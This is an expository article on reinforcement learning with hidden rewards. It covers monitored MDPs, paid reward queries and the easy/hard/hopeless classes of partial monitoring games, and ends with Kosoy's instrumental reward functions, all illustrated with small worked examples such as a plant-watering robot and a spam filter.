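# Learning a reward function together with a policy when the reward is hidden from the agent

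## What changes when an agent cannot see its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to behave. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Game-playing programs, some robots and some data-centre cooling controllers learn this way. Most of the theory assumes that the agent receives a reward after every action.

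Outside games, the agent often can't see its reward. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, list several reasons: the people who give the rewards run out of time, hardware breaks, and a reward that was available in training may be unavailable once the agent is in use. Sometimes the reward is available but costs money to observe. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a clinical trial, where the rewards are patient outcomes that only expensive medical tests can measure. In all these cases the agent's actions still matter, and it has to work out what its reward is and how to earn it from whatever evidence it does get.

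### A robot and a houseplant

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses the example of a robot that waters houseplants. In a version with one plant, the plant is in one of two *states* at each step, dry or wet, and the robot has two *actions*, to water or to wait. The plant is wet at the next step if the robot waters it and dry if the robot waits. Watering a dry plant earns +1, watering a wet one earns −1, and waiting earns 0.

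A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Policies can be compared by their *discounted return*, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9 and a plant starts dry, the policy "water when dry, wait when wet" earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Constant watering earns 1 and then −1 forever, for a return of 1 − 9 = −8. A robot that always waits earns 0. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards and the discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

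The robot does not know the rewards at the start, so it has to try actions to learn what they are worth, which is called *exploration*. Suppose it waters the dry plant, waters it again to see what happens, waits a step, and then settles into the good routine. Over ten steps it earns 4. An agent that knew everything from the start would have earned 5, and the difference of 1 is the robot's *regret*. If each look at a reward subtracts from the agent's total, those deductions also count as regret, because the fully informed agent would not need to look. For a simple task with no states, Krueger and colleagues define regret as the sum over all rounds of the shortfall from the best action's average reward plus the deduction for any look. If the robot loses 0.2 for each of three looks in its first three steps, its regret rises from 1 to 1.6.

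The robot may also hold its beliefs as probabilities. Suppose its *prior*, or initial belief, is that the plant is equally likely to be a fern, which extra water harms, or a bog plant, which thrives on it. Then the owner frowns at the second watering. If the owner frowns 80% of the time when the water does harm and 20% of the time when it does not, Bayes' rule raises the probability of harm to 0.8, which is the robot's *posterior*. A second, independent frown would raise it to about 0.94. Finding the room empty would not change the probability, provided the owner is equally likely to be out whichever plant it is.

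Finally, a *reward model* is the agent's learned estimate of the true reward for each state and action. The simplest kind is a table of the average rewards the agent has seen. After the robot has looked at the reward three times, its table holds +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and 0 for waiting beside a wet one. The entry for waiting beside a dry plant is still empty.

### The two roles of the reward

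In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward defines the task, because the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. The agent also uses the reward as data to improve its policy. When the agent sees the reward at every step, nobody has to distinguish these two uses.

Kazemipour and colleagues separate the reward's two roles, defining the task and giving the agent a signal, with the case of a human supervisor who gives the rewards and then leaves. The signal stops when the supervisor leaves, but the task stays the same, because the supervisor, if present, would still give the same rewards for the same actions. If the robot's owner goes out after the third step, watering the dry plant is still worth +1, even though nobody is there to say so. A *hidden reward* is a true reward that the agent does not observe at every step. It still fully defines the task but loses some or all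 of its use as a signal.

A hidden reward is not the same as a reward of zero. A robot that records 0 whenever it is alone would conclude that, in an empty house, flooding a wet plant is harmless and watering a dry one is pointless. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this rule with neural networks, along with the rule of learning only from steps with a visible reward, and found that either can lead to a poor policy. The robot should instead use its reward model to estimate the missing reward. The true reward still defines the task, so if the model is wrong about ferns, the robot loses reward every time it acts on the error, even if it never finds out.

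### Hidden states and sparse rewards

A hidden reward is different from a hidden state, though the two are easy to confuse, and hidden states have a much longer literature. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the agent does not see the state itself but receives observations that depend on it. For example, a robot tending a plant might see its drooping leaves but not the soil. The robot keeps probabilities for "dry" and "wet" and updates them by Bayes' rule. Mohammedalamen and Bowling note that in the usual treatment the agent still receives its rewards. The robot can therefore learn how well it did even if it is unsure what condition the plant was in.

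*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* is a theoretical essay about agents that can only estimate their reward by experiment. In one example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It sees the colour and position of every ball, so the state is visible. But it does not know which metal is heavier, and it must test a ball to find out whether its sorting earns any reward. State and reward can also both be hidden. The essay starts from POMDPs in which the observations need not reveal the reward, and it treats the familiar setting, in which they do, as a special case.

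*Sparse* rewards are a different problem from hidden ones. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, the agent sees a number at every step, and it is nearly always zero. Learning is slow, but the zeros are accurate. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a small corridor to show that hidden rewards cause trouble even where rewards are plentiful. A coin at the near end of the corridor is worth a little, and a coin at the far end is worth a lot. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. If it takes a coin without pushing the button, the reward still counts, but the agent does not see it. Suppose every empty cell also has a visible penalty, which is larger the further the cell is from the valuable coin. The agent now sees an informative number at almost every step, but it still cannot find out what the coins are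 worth without the button. An agent that assumes the best about whatever it has not seen will take the small coin, because it is closer and ends the penalties sooner.

### Four kinds of feedback

*Feedback* here means anything the agent observes that gives information about the true reward, and it may be blank. The literature covers roughly four kinds.

The agent may be able to observe its reward in exchange for a penalty. In the active reinforcement learning of Krueger and colleagues, the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to make a *query*, which reveals the reward but incurs a fixed penalty. It aims to maximise the total reward, including rewards it does not see, minus the total penalty. Krueger and colleagues assume that the reward follows immediately and that the agent can query only the reward for its current action.

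In other cases, the reward may be visible only under certain conditions, such as when the owner is at home or the agent is in a room with a moisture sensor. Kazemipour and colleagues mention conditions such as pressing a button, carrying a special item and working in an area with instruments. An action can then affect what the agent can see many steps later, unlike a simple purchase. The usual formal model is the monitored MDP, which adds a second process to the environment, called the monitor, that controls when the agent sees its reward. Researchers generally assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows the agent either the real reward or nothing.

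A third possibility is that the agent never receives the reward but does receive another signal that depends on it, such as the owner's frown. The robot could interpret the frown only because the example supplied the 80% and the 20%. Without those numbers, it would have to learn what a frown means with no reward to check its interpretation against. It is also easy to misjudge what a signal measures. Krueger and colleagues describe TAMER, a framework for learning from a human teacher, which typically assumes that the teacher's signals express an action's long-run value, not its immediate reward. A learner that treated these signals as rewards and added them up would count the same future benefit again at every step.

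Another signal that depends on the reward is the judgement of a person who has seen only part of what happened. The owner comes home, glances at the plant from the doorway and is satisfied, because the leaves are green and the waterlogged roots are out of sight. The errors in this judgement depend on what the person could see, which the robot's own behaviour partly determines. The person may also see more than the agent does. Krueger and colleagues point out that a human judging the current situation can take account of features missing from the agent's description of it.

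### What the missing signal changes

Some problems become impossible to learn. Kazemipour and colleagues describe an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never observe what lies on the left, so it cannot learn from practice whether left is the best choice or among the worst.

The agent may learn nothing from good actions. In the coin corridor, the best policy is to walk to the valuable coin and leave the button alone, but an agent that does this gets no confirmation that it is right. Ordinarily, an agent learns an action's reward by trying it, but when observing rewards carries a penalty, it may try an action without learning the reward. Krueger and colleagues conclude that in a task without states, such an agent should try an apparently inferior action only if it also accepts the penalty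 to see the result.

Informative actions may be ones that the agent already knows are poor. An agent usually tries something new because it might be the best option. When observing the reward carries a penalty, acting and observing is never the best option, because the same action without the observation always earns more, by exactly the amount of the penalty. The agent still has to make some of these observations in order to learn.

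The policy also affects which rewards the agent sees. Suppose the robot waters dry plants five times while the owner is watching and wet plants five times while she is out. The rewards it has seen average +1, but the true average over all ten waterings is 0. This bias can arise even if nobody lies to the robot and the robot doesn't intend it.

An agent that cannot see its reward can still learn how its world behaves, because it still sees one state follow another. Krueger and colleagues note that it is sometimes best to do this first and query the reward afterwards, where the answer can affect a decision. For example, every game of chess passes through the opening position exactly once whatever the player does, so querying the reward of that position would be a waste.

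### Two senses of decoupling

Work on hidden rewards uses the idea of decoupling in two ways that have little to do with each other.

One change is in how we define the reward. In the classical setting, the agent can observe its reward or compute it from its observations. *Imperceptible rewards* drops this requirement and lets the reward depend on the world outside the agent's record. The essay's example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She cares about the result but will probably never see it.

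One workaround is to replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's observations. According to the essay, this leaves the expected reward of every policy unchanged but distorts the regret. For example, suppose one of two levers always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, each is equally likely to be the good one, and no observation ever reveals which it is. The expected reward of either lever is then always ½, so every policy has zero regret under the substituted reward. But an agent that knew which lever was good would earn 1 on each pull, and measured against that agent, expected regret grows by ½ with each pull.

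The other sense of decoupling concerns how the agent collects evidence. *Decoupled feedback* is feedback about a state or action that reaches the agent whether or not it is in that state or takes that action. If an owner comments only on the rooms a robot enters, the feedback is coupled, and a robot that avoids the room with the dying fern will hear nothing about the fern. If the owner instead comments on photographs of all the plants in random order, the robot will eventually hear about it. Krueger and colleagues let their agents query only the present step. They leave questions about past or hypothetical actions to future work, and suggest that such questions make sense where the agent's description of the state captures every feature that matters. Their setting is therefore decoupled only in the first sense, that the reward counts whether or not the agent observes it.

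## Checking whether the feedback is enough to learn from

Some feedback is not enough for any agent to learn from, so it makes sense to check the feedback before building the agent. Partial monitoring is the theory of repeated choice in which the feedback may not reveal the payoff of the action taken. For a large family of tasks without states, it determines exactly when the feedback is enough. The reasoning behind it also gives a test for tasks with states.

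*Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss* (Piccolboni and Schindelhauer, 2000) separates the feedback from the reward. Much of the earlier work on repeated choice had used the reward itself as the feedback, and Piccolboni and Schindelhauer called the separation the most notable feature of their approach. They had practical problems in mind. In one, a server chooses how much data to send over a link and learns only whether congestion occurred. In another, a factory can find out whether an item works only by destroying it. The factory wants to avoid both shipping broken items and destroying working ones, and it cannot rely on customers to report faults.

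### A spam filter that can ask

A finite partial monitoring game consists of two tables, each with a row for every action and a column for every *outcome*, meaning whatever the environment does in a round. The loss matrix L gives the loss for each action and outcome, where a loss is a reward with its sign reversed. The feedback matrix Φ (some papers call it the signal matrix) gives the symbol that the learner sees. In each round, the learner picks an action, the environment picks an outcome, and the learner sees the symbol but neither the outcome nor the loss.

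The learner knows both tables from the start, but the rewards can still be hidden. An outcome can specify what every action would earn in that round, in which case not knowing the rewards means not knowing how often each outcome occurs.

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) illustrates the theory with a simplified spam filter. The filter can file each email as spam, deliver it, or ask the user whether it is spam. A wrong guess incurs a loss of 1, a right guess incurs no loss, and asking incurs a fixed loss c. The filter gets information only when it asks.

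| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if legitimate | Feedback if spam | Feedback if legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File as spam | 0 | 1 | blank | blank |
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | blank | blank |
| Ask | c | c | "spam" | "legitimate" |

Let p be the share of emails that are legitimate. Filing everything as spam loses p per email on average, delivering everything loses 1 − p, and asking loses c. If c = 0.8, filing is best when p is below ½, delivering is best when p is above ½, and asking is never best. Filing and delivering are *neighbours* because the ranges of p where they are best share a border. With more outcomes, the ranges become regions of a higher-dimensional space, and neighbours are actions whose regions share a full face.

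### Global and local observability

To choose well, the filter only needs to identify which action loses least, not how much each one loses. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, use the fact that subtracting the same number from every entry in a column of the loss matrix leaves the regret unchanged. If a server fault added 0.3 to the loss of all three actions, the filter could ignore it, because no action would avoid it. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that in some games the learner cannot estimate the losses of individual actions but can still estimate the differences between them, and that this is enough.

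Two actions a and b are *globally observable* if there is a function v, which assigns a number to each action and symbol, such that for every outcome i

Σₖ v(k, Φ(k, i)) = L(a, i) − L(b, i),

where the sum runs over all actions k. In words, it must be possible to attach numbers to the symbols so that, whatever the outcome, the numbers from all the actions add up to the difference in loss between a and b. The learner can play only one action per round. It gets around this by choosing its action at random and dividing the number it collects by the probability of the action it chose, which makes the average come out right.

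For the filter, the loss from filing an email minus the loss from delivering it is −1 if the email is spam and +1 if it is legitimate. So v can be −1 when the user answers "spam", +1 when the user answers "legitimate", and 0 for the blanks. Suppose the filter asks about a random 10% of emails and records −10 for "spam", +10 for "legitimate" and 0 when it does not ask. If 60% of emails are legitimate, the average record is 0.1 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = 0.2. This equals the true difference in average loss, which is 0.6 per email for filing and 0.4 for delivering.

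*Local observability* restricts which actions may supply the information. Two neighbours a and b are locally observable if the equation can still hold when v is zero for every action except a, b and any others that are also optimal wherever a and b tie. With c = 0.8, only filing and delivering can have nonzero v. Both always return a blank, so their values of v add up to the same total for spam and for legitimate email. The equation requires a total of −1 in one case and +1 in the other, so the pair is not locally observable, although it is globally observable.

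When the loss from asking is small, say c = 0.2, asking is the best action whenever p lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so it now lies between the two guesses and is a neighbour of each. The loss from filing minus the loss from asking is −0.2 on spam and 0.8 on legitimate email, and the filter can work out both differences from the user's answers. The same is true of the other guess and asking, so the game is now locally observable.

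A whole game is globally or locally observable if all its pairs of neighbours are.

### Four rates of regret

The usual measure of a game's difficulty is its minimax regret, the lowest worst-case regret any learner can achieve. In finite games, this regret grows with the number of rounds n at one of only four rates.

| Class | Condition | Regret over n rounds | Order at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
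| Trivial | One action is best whatever the outcomes | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable, but not trivial | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | n | 1,000,000 |

These are growth rates, with constants dropped. In easy and hard games the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the learner eventually does about as well as if it had known the best action. In a hopeless game the average may never shrink. No finite game has a regret that grows at a rate between those of the classes, such as n^(0.6).

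Lattimore and Szepesvári calculate that the spam filter is trivial if c = 0, easy if c is above 0 and at most ½, and hard if c is above ½. If the filter cannot ask at all, it is hopeless. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) distinguishes easy games from hard ones by how much regret the informative action adds, which is small in easy games and large in hard ones. "Easy" refers only to the regret. According to *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019), good algorithms are most difficult to design and analyse for easy games.

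A game can give a learner plenty of feedback without letting it learn which action is better. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes a game with six outcomes and two actions. The first action loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 depending on the outcome, and the second loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. The feedback identifies each of the first four outcomes but gives the same symbol for the fifth and sixth. Suppose outcome 1 occurs 45% of the time and the ambiguous symbol appears the other 55%. If that symbol always stands for outcome 5, the first action is better by 0.6 per round on average. If it always stands for outcome 6, the second action is better by 0.5. The learner sees identical feedback in both cases, so whatever mixture of actions it plays, in one of them its average loss is at least 0.27 per round higher than that of the better action.

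A game can also be hard without any action that looks like a query. In another example from Bartók and colleagues, a seller posts a price and learns only whether the buyer accepts. Suppose the possible prices are 1, 2 and 3, a missed sale loses 2, and a sale below the buyer's limit loses the difference. If half the buyers would pay at most 1 and the other half would pay 3, then posting 1 and posting 3 both lose 1 on average, while posting 2 loses 1.5. Now suppose a few of the buyers who would pay at most 1 become willing to pay 2. Posting 3 is then slightly better than posting 1, but the seller can't detect the change by posting either price, because those buyers still accept 1 and refuse 3. The seller can detect it only by posting 2, which loses about 0.5 more on average each time.

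### Who proved what, and about which environments

The results come in an adversarial and a stochastic version. In the adversarial version, the environment may fix any sequence of outcomes in advance, and regret compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. In the stochastic version, the environment draws each outcome independently from a fixed, unknown distribution, and regret compares the learner with the action that has the lowest expected loss. The stochastic definition is closer to the one in the houseplant example, where the comparison was with a fully informed agent.

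For the adversarial version, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved that every finite game either allows regret of order n^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor, or forces regret proportional to n. In *Regret minimization under partial monitoring* (2006), Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz improved the first bound to n^(2/3), or n^(−1/3) per round, for every game in which the average regret can vanish. They also used a version of the spam filter example to show that no better rate is possible in general. But many games, including ordinary ones in which the learner sees its own reward, allow n^(1/2), and it was unclear what distinguished them from the rest.

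Antos and colleagues answered this for almost all games with two outcomes. Bartók and colleagues extended the answer to any finite number of outcomes. Their stochastic theorem covers every finite game, but their adversarial theorem excludes *degenerate* games, which contain duplicate actions or actions that can tie for best but never be the only best one. When c is exactly ½, asking is an action of this second kind, since it is optimal only when p = ½, where it ties with both guesses. Lattimore and Szepesvári proved the adversarial theorem for degenerate games too, and corrected errors in some of the earlier proofs. These games matter because an action that is never uniquely best may still provide the information that moves a game from one class to another. A logarithmic factor remained in the upper bound for easy games until *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial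 Monitoring* (2019) removed it.

All four rates describe the worst case. Bartók and colleagues prove that for a fixed distribution of outcomes, regret in a locally observable game can be limited to logarithmic growth in n. They also find conditions on the environment under which a hard game allows a rate of about n^(1/2). The spam filter with c = 0.8 is hard because p might be very close to ½. If 95% of emails are legitimate, a few questions are enough to tell whether p is above or below ½.

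### Why paying to see a reward is hard

A *bandit* is a task without states in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, each with its own unknown average reward. Normally the learner sees the reward of the arm it picks, which puts the game in the easy class. Krueger and colleagues study a version in which the learner sees the reward only if it makes a query, and each query subtracts c from its total reward. They treat this version as a partial monitoring game with twice as many actions, since the learner can pick each arm with or without a query, and they place it in the hard class.

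This is because the game is globally observable but not locally observable. Queries reveal the differences between arms, but they only provide information, so an action with a query is never optimal when c is above zero, however small. The neighbours are therefore all arms without queries, and these return only blanks. The spam filter, by contrast, becomes easy once c is ½ or less, because asking the user also saves the filter from a possible mistake and so can be the best action in its own right.

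A rough calculation gives the rate. Suppose the learner makes m queries and then commits to the arm that looks best. After m noisy observations, its estimates are off by about 1/√m. It will usually notice a gap between two arms that is much larger than this, and a much smaller gap matters little. In the worst case the gap is about 1/√m, and the learner may pick the wrong arm and lose that amount in nearly all of the n rounds. The regret is therefore about

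cm + n/√m.

With m queries, the regret is cm + n/√m, so more queries raise the first term and lower the second. The derivative, c − n/(2m^(3/2)), is zero at m = (n/(2c))^(2/3), where the regret is about 1.9 × c^(1/3) × n^(2/3).

With n = 1,000,000 and c = 1, the formula gives about 6,300 queries. These add 6,300 to the regret and the remaining error adds about 12,600, for a total near 18,900. If each query cost 8 instead of 1, the learner would make a quarter as many queries and its regret would double. These figures leave out constants that depend on the number of arms and how noisy the rewards are, so they show how regret scales but can't be used as a budget. The calculation also assumes that the learner makes all its queries first. The lower bounds of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and of Bartók and colleagues show that no other schedule achieves a better rate in the worst case, though when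 the learner stops querying still matters a great deal in practice.

When the learner observes rewards for free, it gives up reward only when it plays the worse arm, and each such play loses the gap between the arms, Δ. Detecting the gap takes about 1/Δ² plays, for a total loss of about 1/Δ. The loss over n rounds also can't exceed nΔ. The smaller of these two amounts is largest when Δ = 1/√n, where both equal √n, or 1,000 for a million rounds. Nearly equal arms are hard to tell apart whether or not observations are free. With free observations, each try loses little because the arms are nearly equal, but a learner that is charged for observations loses the full charge each time, however small the gap.

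### Games with contexts and states

A real spam filter sees the text of an email before it decides what to do. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, study games like this, where the learner sees a *context* before each choice and the probabilities of the outcomes depend on it. These games still divide into easy and hard ones, at least in how regret grows with n. The old lower bounds still apply, because a game without contexts is one in which the context never changes. Earlier algorithms already reached the right rates, but in every round they had to solve an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

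Balagopalan and colleagues replace that step with simple rules for exploration. Their algorithm explores at random in a small fraction of rounds in hard games. In easy games, it gives each action a probability that falls as the action's estimated disadvantage grows. Their guarantees assume that the true relation between contexts and outcomes is among the models the learner considers. In one example, a question-answering service has a cheap, weak language model and an expensive, strong one. The service sees the weak model's answer and decides whether to send it to the user or pay for the strong model's answer. It finds out whether the weak answer was right only if it pays. The game is easy because the service also delivers the strong answer it has paid for. The method did better than earlier ones in tests on this task and on a synthetic version of the spam filter.

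The four classes also hold in some games with infinitely many outcomes. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves this, up to logarithmic factors, for games with finitely many actions whose rewards and feedback depend linearly on an unknown parameter. It leaves the question open for continuous ranges of actions.

Adding states makes this harder because an action then also affects which situations the learner will face and what it can see there. Parisi and colleagues note that monitored MDPs include partial monitoring and paid queries as special cases. Their proof that an agent can learn an optimal policy assumes, among other things, that every reward is visible in at least one situation the agent can reach. This is a stronger assumption than the theory of partial monitoring suggests is necessary, since in partial monitoring the learner needs to know only the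 differences in reward that affect its choice. Their proof also covers only what happens in the limit and doesn't sort problems into classes by regret.

### A test for a given task

The idea behind global observability gives a test that works with or without states. Candidate reward functions belong in the same group if they would produce the same feedback with the same probabilities whatever the agent did. The test is whether each group has a single policy that is optimal for every reward function in it. If a group has no such policy, no amount of experience will let the agent identify an optimal policy when the true reward function is in that group.

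In a finite partial monitoring game, the test gives the same result as checking for global observability. If a game is not globally observable, some change in the outcome frequencies leaves the feedback from every action unchanged but alters the difference in loss between two neighbouring actions. If those actions are tied, the change makes one of them better, and the opposite change makes the other better. Balagopalan and colleagues stress that what matters is whether two hypotheses lead to different distributions of feedback, not how different the hypotheses are.

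The houseplant robot shows how to apply the test. Its reward table still lacked an entry for waiting beside a dry plant. Suppose the robot can never observe that reward, and call it w. The possible reward functions then differ only in w, so the robot cannot use the feedback to distinguish them. With γ = 0.9 and a dry plant at the start, watering when dry and waiting when wet still has a return of about 5.26, whatever w is. Always waiting keeps the plant dry and has a return of w/(1 − 0.9), or 10w. So the first policy is optimal as long as w is below about 0.53. If the owner can promise that neglecting a dry plant is never worth more than 0.5, the task passes the test, and the robot can behave optimally without learning w.

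If w might be either 0 or 1, the task fails this check. A robot that waters gives up about 4.74 of return if w is 1, and a robot that always waits gives up about 5.26 if w is 0. The designer has to add feedback that reveals w, find a reason to rule out one of the values, or choose a rule for acting without ever learning w. If no experiment could distinguish the two values, the designer may have to reconsider how the task defines its reward.

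When the list of candidate rewards is infinite, as it often is, it helps to look for changes to the reward that leave the feedback the same. Suppose the owner only says which of two equally long days went better. Adding 1 to the reward at every step would not change the owner's answers. It would not change the best policy for the houseplant robot either, because that robot works indefinitely. In a maze that ends at the exit, however, the same addition can change the best policy. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 5 for leaving, a robot standing at the exit should leave at once. If every step earns an extra 1, leaving is worth 6 and wandering around forever is worth 10, so the robot should stay. The owner's comparisons are therefore enough for the houseplant task but not for the maze.

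Passing the test shows only that learning is possible. How fast the agent can learn depends on whether it can behave well and still tell apart reward functions that come from different groups and call for different policies. If it can tell two of them apart only by taking actions that are clearly worse under both, as with a paid query, learning should proceed at the slower rate of the hard class.

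## Defining the reward by what an experiment could reveal

A task can fail the test in the previous section because of how its designer wrote down the reward. The designer models the world with hidden states and assigns a reward to each, and two states may get different rewards even though no observation could ever tell them apart. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on learning theory for AI alignment, proposes a definition of reward that rules this out. Under her definition, the agent must be able to estimate any reward by an experiment, though the experiment may be slow, expensive or destructive.

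### A reward that no agent can learn

Kosoy first tries the natural approach of letting the reward in a POMDP depend on the hidden state. Her first example has three hidden states: a starting state with a reward of ½, a good state with a reward of 1 and a bad state with a reward of 0. The agent has two actions, left and right. Under one hypothesis, right always leads to the good state and left to the bad one. Under the other, it is the reverse. The agent sees the same blank observation at every step.

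The agent knows what each state is worth, and it can't make an irreversible mistake, because both actions are available at every step. But it still can't learn which action to take. The right action is different under each hypothesis, and the agent would see only blanks under either one, even after a million moves to the right.

Suppose the hypotheses are equally likely and γ = 0.9. An agent that knew the truth would earn ½ at the first step and 1 at every later one, for a return of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. Any other agent is in the good state half the time on average, so its expected return is 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 and its expected regret is 4.5. Multiplying the regret by 1 − γ gives an average per step, which we can compare across discount factors. The average regret is 0.45 when γ = 0.9 and 0.495 when γ = 0.99, and it approaches ½ as γ approaches 1. In a learnable task, the average regret would fall towards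 zero, because a more patient agent has longer to benefit from what it learns.

The reward is *unobservable*, which is a worse problem than being imperceptible. Alice may never see the people her malaria donation helps, but someone could visit them and check how they are, so their welfare is only imperceptible to her. Kosoy compares the unobservable reward in her example to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whether or not it exists.

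### Replacing the reward with its expected value

The obvious repair is the workaround mentioned earlier, which gives the agent an expected reward that it can calculate after each step:

perceived reward(history) = E[true reward | history].

With equally likely hypotheses, the perceived reward is always ½, as it was for the two levers, and the regret of 4.5 disappears.

The effect is easier to see when the agent favours one hypothesis. Suppose it assigns probability 0.8 to the hypothesis that right is the good action.

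| Policy | Expected return | Regret with the true reward | Regret with the perceived reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 7.7 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Always left | 2.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |

Going right beats going left by 5.4 on either measure. The replacement has only lowered the standard of comparison, from 9.5 to 7.7.

A Bayesian could defend the repair by pointing out that an agent that maximises its expected return would choose the same policy before and after the replacement. Classical decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, doesn't require utility to be observable. If no evidence could improve the agent's guess, it seems pointless to penalise the agent by 1.8 for guessing.

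Kosoy objects to the agent that the replacement uses for comparison, which knows how the world will respond to its actions but has to calculate its reward as if it didn't. The robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight shows why this is odd. Suppose it sorts one ball per step and earns 1 for each ball in the right bin and 0 otherwise. At the start, gold and silver are equally likely to be the heavier metal. Weighing a ball shows which is heavier but takes two steps, during which the robot earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, guessing has an expected return of 5, and weighing first has a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A robot that already knew which metal was heavier would start sorting at once and earn 10. With the perceived reward, however, each correctly sorted ball would count for only ½ until the robot had weighed one. It would do best to weigh a ball whose weight it already knew, which would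 also give a return of 8.1.

The replacement therefore hides the reward an agent loses while learning, as well as its failure to learn in a task where learning is impossible. Kosoy also warns that a general-purpose learning algorithm might need far more computation to handle the perceived reward, because it depends on the whole history, whereas the original reward depended on the current state. The replacement is harmless for choosing a policy given fixed beliefs. But a regret bound is supposed to show whether an agent can improve on its initial beliefs, so a regret analysis has to keep the true reward.

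### States made of predictions

Kosoy's solution is to attach rewards to predictions rather than to the states of a POMDP, which are labels in somebody's model. These predictions form an *instrumental state*, which specifies what the agent would observe, and with what probability, for every course of action it might take.

She builds this up one step at a time. With no steps left, there is nothing to predict, so there is only one instrumental state. With one step left, a state gives the probability of each observation for each action. With two steps left, it also gives the one-step state the agent would be in after each action and each observation that could follow it. Continuing without end gives the infinite version, which amounts to a complete description of an environment as the agent could experience it.

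Instrumental states have two useful properties. First, if two of them differ, then under some policy they produce observations with different probabilities, so an agent could in principle tell them apart statistically. Second, if the agent faces one state with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, its situation is also an instrumental state, the weighted mixture of the two.

In the left-and-right example, the good and bad states both lead to blanks forever. They are therefore the same instrumental state and must have the same reward, which means the reward that caused the trouble can't be expressed. In terms of the previous section's test, hypotheses that would always produce the same feedback now always have the same reward function.

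### Which rewards are allowed

A reward on instrumental states must meet two further conditions. The first is that it must be *affine*, meaning that the reward of a mixture is the mixture of the rewards:

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(ν).

Suppose the robot can test a ball in acid or in a furnace, each test destroys the ball, and the ball either passes or fails. The one-step instrumental state of a ball is then a pair (x, y), where x is the probability that it would pass in acid and y is the probability that it would pass in the furnace. The possible pairs form a square. Suppose also that half the balls in one crate would pass both tests and half would fail both, while in another crate half would pass only in acid and half only in the furnace. A ball drawn at random from either crate is at the centre of the square, because it has a 50% chance of passing whichever test the robot picks.

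If the designer rewarded balls on which the two tests would agree, the first crate would earn 1 per ball and the second would earn 0. But no experiment on the balls can distinguish the crates, however many balls the robot destroys, so this reward depends on something unobservable and the affine condition excludes it. A reward of ¾x + ¼y satisfies the condition, and the robot can estimate it by choosing acid three times out of four and scoring 1 for each ball that passes its test.

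Kosoy supports the condition with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that an agent with coherent preferences between lotteries acts as if it maximises an expected value. An agent can't distinguish a mixture of instrumental states from a lottery over them, so it should value both the same.

The second condition is that the reward must be *continuous*, so that states with nearly the same predictions have nearly the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a ball that will never tarnish and 0 for one that eventually will. A ball that tarnishes after a thousand steps looks like a permanently shiny one for the first 999. The later a ball tarnishes, the closer its predictions are to those of a permanently shiny ball, but its reward stays at 0 instead of approaching 1. An experiment that has to finish therefore can't confirm that a ball's reward is 1.

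A small change makes this reward acceptable. Suppose a ball that tarnishes at step n and stays tarnished is worth 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and one that stays shiny forever is worth 1. The robot can wait a random number of steps, with a 10% chance of stopping at each step, then look at the ball and score 1 if it is still shiny and 0 otherwise. The chance that the wait ends before step n is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so the average score equals the reward. The average wait is nine steps, even though the reward depends on an unlimited future.

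### An experiment for every reward

The random wait is an example of what Kosoy calls a *terminable policy*. This is a policy with an extra option, to stop, which it is certain to take sooner or later in any environment. Combining it with a bounded score r for each possible record h of the experiment defines a reward,

R(μ) = E[r(h)],

where the average is over the records the experiment would produce from state μ. This gives a second definition of an *instrumental reward function*: it is the average score of some experiment that is certain to end.

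Kosoy's first theorem shows that the two definitions are equivalent. One direction is fairly easy to prove. The average score in a mixture of environments is the same mixture of their average scores, so the reward is affine. It is also continuous, because the chance that the experiment lasts longer than n steps shrinks to zero uniformly across environments as n grows, so predictions about the distant future hardly affect the score.

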